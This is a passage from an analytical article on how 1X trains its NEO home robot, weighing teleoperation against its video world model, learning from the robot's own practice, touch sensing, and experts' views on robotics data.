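Suppose that 10,000 NEOs each do chores for two hours a day, or 20,000 robot-hours in total. If people control the robots for half of that time, 1X needs 1,250 eight-hour shifts a day. If NEO improves and people control it for only 5% of the time, 1X needs 125 shifts a day.

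| Robots | Share of time under an operator | Shifts a day | Teleoperated hours a day | Autonomous hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 1,250 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 125 | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 1,250 | 10,000 | 190,000 |

Better autonomy cuts both the wage bill and the supply of new demonstrations by 90%. The 1,000 hours that remain are probably more useful per hour, because they come from chores that NEO can't yet do. A policy that learns only by imitation gets little from the 19,000 hours in which NEO worked alone, since copying those recordings would teach it to repeat its own mistakes. With 100,000 robots, operators would again record 10,000 hours a day, and 1X would again pay for 1,250 shifts.

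The 5% might not stay at 5% either. The Decoder's *1x technologies uses world models to optimize robot training* cites 1X's example of a T-shirt-folding model whose performance fell over 50 days. 1X said that changes in a robot's surroundings could cause large swings in performance within days. Homes change constantly, so operators would spend some of their time maintaining skills the robot had already learned.

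### Børnich's change of emphasis

In January 2026, Børnich began saying that intelligence should scale with the number of robots deployed instead of the number of people gathering data, according to the news summary *AI startup says it's relying less on humans to train its robot*. In the press release that AAP carried, 1X described the speed of human operators as a long-standing bottleneck. A spokesperson said more cautiously that the update "significantly reduces" teleoperation and that people would still sometimes pilot early robots.

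Børnich had said in 2025 that the operator would eventually go away, so this was not a complete reversal. The proposed replacement was new, and 1X's publicity conflated two replacements. *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model* quotes Børnich as saying that NEO can learn from "internet-scale video", which means video of other people. The news summary describes learning from video that NEO records itself.

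A robot that learns from other people's videos needs fewer demonstrations, but it learns no faster when 1X ships more robots. NEO's intelligence can scale with the fleet only if NEO improves from its own attempts. The results 1X published in January are about learning from other people's videos.

### How the 1X World Model controls NEO

A world model predicts what will happen next in a scene. 1X built an earlier one from thousands of hours of EVE recordings and used it as a simulator in which engineers could test policies without running a robot. The 2026 version controls NEO directly. It takes an instruction, such as "open the sliding door", and one image from NEO's camera, and generates a five-second video of NEO doing the job. An inverse dynamics model then infers which movements would lead from one frame of the video to the next, and NEO carries them out.

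1X (2026) started with a video model of 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), already trained on web video. Engineers then trained it on 900 hours of first-person video of people doing things with their hands. The model learned how people handle objects but still did poorly at generating videos of NEO doing the same. They next trained it on 70 hours of robot data, and it learned what NEO looks like and how it moves. More than 98% of those recordings showed NEO picking things up or putting them down. They trained the inverse dynamics model separately on 400 hours of robot data, some of it random movement.

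Børnich objected to YouTube as training data because a video doesn't contain the commands that moved the hand. In this design, the inverse dynamics model supplies those commands. The model only has to learn how NEO's body moves, so its training data doesn't need to show anyone doing a chore well.

1X doesn't say how much of the robot data came from operators. It says the model handles new tasks without "any related teleoperated demonstrations", but operators could still have demonstrated picking and placing. The 70 hours were filtered for quality, so they probably came mostly from operators, though an earlier policy could have produced some of them. Even if people controlled NEO for all 470 hours, that would be only about 59 eight-hour shifts. 1X says the usual approach needs tens of thousands of hours of robot data, which is at least 40 times as much.

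### What it could and couldn't do

1X had NEO attempt each task 30 times. Only grabbing a bag of chips was familiar from the robot data. NEO still had some success at opening a sliding door, ironing and steaming a shirt, handling a watering can and scrubbing a dish. It failed every time at pouring cereal and drawing a smiley face, though 30 failures in 30 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 10%.

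The successes are good evidence that knowledge from human video can reach a robot. NEO's own data was almost all picking and placing, yet it opened a door. To check where the ability came from, 1X trained a version without the egocentric video and compared the two on the same robot. They did about equally well at grabbing chips, but only the version with both the egocentric video and more detailed captions succeeded at the dish task. When people rated the generated videos, egocentric training improved the ratings for new tasks and unfamiliar objects, but made no difference or lowered them slightly for familiar ones.

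1X did not test whether spending the same money on more teleoperation would work better. Adding 900 hours of egocentric video improved performance on new tasks, but a few hundred hours of operators scrubbing dishes through NEO might have helped as much or more. The result on familiar tasks hints at this, because human video added little where 1X already had good robot data.

In another test, NEO tried to pull a tissue from a box. It succeeded 30% of the time with one generated video and 45% of the time when the best of eight was chosen before it moved. 1X presumably didn't run 30 trials of each method, because 45% of 30 isn't a whole number. The gain may be partly luck, since with 20 trials of each, the difference would be nine successes against six.

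The improvement is also small for eight tries. If each video independently had a 30% chance of working, and someone could always spot one that would, NEO would succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94). Either the eight videos tended to fail together, or a good video was hard to recognise. 1X reports a problem that fits the second explanation. Some videos look right, but NEO reaches too far or not far enough when it acts them out, because the model estimates depth poorly.

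Speed is another obstacle. The model takes 11 seconds to generate five seconds of video, and the inverse dynamics model takes another second. If NEO waits for each clip, a chore with one minute of movement takes almost three and a half minutes. More importantly, NEO can't replan during those five seconds if the tissue tears or the cup slips. The policy in EVE's 2024 video sent new commands ten times a second.

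1X argues that the success rates don't have to be high yet. Any rate above zero gives NEO some successes to learn from, and more robots will produce more of them. Learning this way would make intelligence scale with the fleet, but in January it was still a plan. It works best for tasks like the tissue, where a robot succeeds once in every three or four tries and a failure does no harm. NEO had no successes at pouring cereal, so it would have none to learn from, and the simplest way to provide some is to have an operator pour it.

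### Teleoperation stays in the recipe

In June, 1X still planned to train on data from operators. When 1X (2026) announced its World Model Lab, a research group for training world models from scratch, it listed the data sources as web media, egocentric human video, simulation, "dexterous remote operated robot data" and on-policy data from NEO, but gave no proportions. The word "dexterous" suggests that 1X wanted operators mainly for difficult work with the hands, where the January model did worst.

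The lab's head, Sam Sinha, came from the video-generation company Luma AI. Sinha and Børnich both objected to adding robot data only at the end of training, to a model that has already learned from other material. Sinha called that approach "fundamentally broken" (Koetsier, *1X Launches Humanoid Robot World Model Lab*). 1X had trained its own January model this way, adding the 70 hours of NEO data last, so their objection applies to it too.

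If robot data has to be included in training from the start, 1X will need far more of it, because 70 hours would be too little to matter alongside the web video. Some could come from NEOs working without operators. 1X wrote in June that the size of its fleet was "no longer the bottleneck" for collecting data, but NEO had probably not reached any customers by then. Until it does, operators and staff homes are the most likely sources, so the new plan could increase the demand for teleoperation before reducing it.

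### Learning from practice

The best evidence that robots can improve from their own attempts comes from another company, Physical Intelligence. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and added more demonstrations of each task. Then the robots tried the tasks themselves, and in some attempts an operator watched and took over when something went wrong.

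People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learned from those marks to estimate how many steps remained to finish the job. The system labelled the robot's actions as good if they brought success closer than the network had predicted, and it labelled all of the operators' corrections as good too. The policy trained on everything, including the failures, with these labels attached, and was then instructed to act in the "good" way when it was put to work. A method like this can use the autonomous hours that plain imitation wastes, although someone still has to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

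Practice more than doubled successes per hour on the espresso and harder laundry tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These results are much closer to a usable product than NEO's 45% success rate with a tissue.

Amin and colleagues also explain why the older loop of deployment and intervention may stall. They write that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive and that even expert operators correct it inconsistently. Corrections can fix large mistakes, but they don't make a robot faster. This makes it less likely that DAgger-style corrections will be enough, and supports Børnich's turn towards the robot's own experience.

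Physical Intelligence's work doesn't show that 1X can do without operators. The company began with far more demonstrations than 1X used in January, and its main comparison combines the robot's attempts with the operators' corrections, so the benefit of each is unclear. The practice also made robots reliable at particular tasks, one at a time, and did not produce a robot that can do whatever chore it is given.

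### What the operator can't feel

Some roboticists doubt that either teleoperation or video records the right things. Rodney Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that both leave out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

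He argues more broadly that learning from raw data has succeeded where engineers already knew how to capture the important part of the signal. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need to hear to understand speech, and cameras had long recorded images that people could interpret. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording touch and playing it back.

The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. The woman did light the match without feeling in her fingertips, only slowly, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. The espresso robots had cameras and measured the positions of their joints and grippers, but they ground, tamped and poured without touch sensors. Robots can evidently do some delicate jobs without touch, though buttoning a shirt or handling a wet glass may require it.

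NEO's new hands have touch sensors that measure pressure, sideways force and the start of a slip, according to 钟 (2026) in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*. When a grape begins to fall, the hand can support it from below instead of squeezing harder, though a script or an operator produced some of the movements in 1X's demonstration.

Sensors in the hand don't solve the problem for teleoperation. Børnich conceded in 2025 that NEO's hands could sense more than 1X could pass on to an operator. If the operator can't feel a grape slipping, the recording will contain the slip but not a person's reaction to it, so a policy that imitates the operator is unlikely to learn to use the touch data. Web video is worse because it contains no touch data at all. Practice is the most promising of the three, since a robot can learn which pressures to avoid by breaking enough grapes. Brooks's objection therefore counts against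 1X's reliance on human video but supports the use of on-policy data.

Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasted this with a forecast by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that the problem was "a few years" away. Both men have a commercial interest in the question. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, and Brooks's company builds wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they aren't humanoids.

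### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, writes in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated data set he knew of contained about one year of data. He expects general-purpose robots eventually, but not from people teleoperating robots through one task at a time.

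The 100,000 years cited at the start of this section is about 876 million hours. Operators who record 10,000 hours a day would need 240 years to collect that much, and at 1,000 hours a day they would need 2,400. If every hour a robot works counts, the 120,000 hours a day in Børnich's rough calculation would reach the total in 20 years. This is a strong argument for learning that scales with the number of robots, provided the robots exist and their autonomous hours are useful.

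The comparison assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, which nobody has established. It might need less if it can also learn from video, as 1X hopes. Goldberg was sceptical of that too, because although YouTube holds roughly 35,000 years of video, extracting precise three-dimensional movements from a flat picture is very difficult. 1X partly avoids this by generating a video of NEO and extracting the movements from that, so it doesn't have to measure the movements of human fingers. But NEO tends to reach too far or not far enough, which is much the same problem of getting precise movements from flat video.

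Goldberg also doubted simulation, another part of the World Model Lab's approach. It works well for walking and even backflips, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Goldberg prefers a data flywheel that starts with a narrow job. Engineers program much of the robot's behaviour by conventional methods so that it is reliable enough to sell, then train it on the data it collects at work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has machines that sort parcels by themselves, with a person helping when they drop one a few times an hour. In four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected 22 years' worth of data. The Robot Report notes that other leading roboticists remain divided over whether to rely on more data or on this kind of engineering.

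Ambi's record is the strongest case against Børnich's decision to leave industry for the home, because its robots did paying work while they learned. Børnich would reply that parcels lack variety, and Goldberg agrees that general-purpose robots need varied data. Handling more parcels won't teach a robot to iron a shirt. Goldberg proposes moving to related skills one at a time, as Ambi did when it went from sorting parcels to stacking them. That route looks slower than putting humanoids in homes, but Ambi had its 22 years of data before 1X delivered its first NEO.
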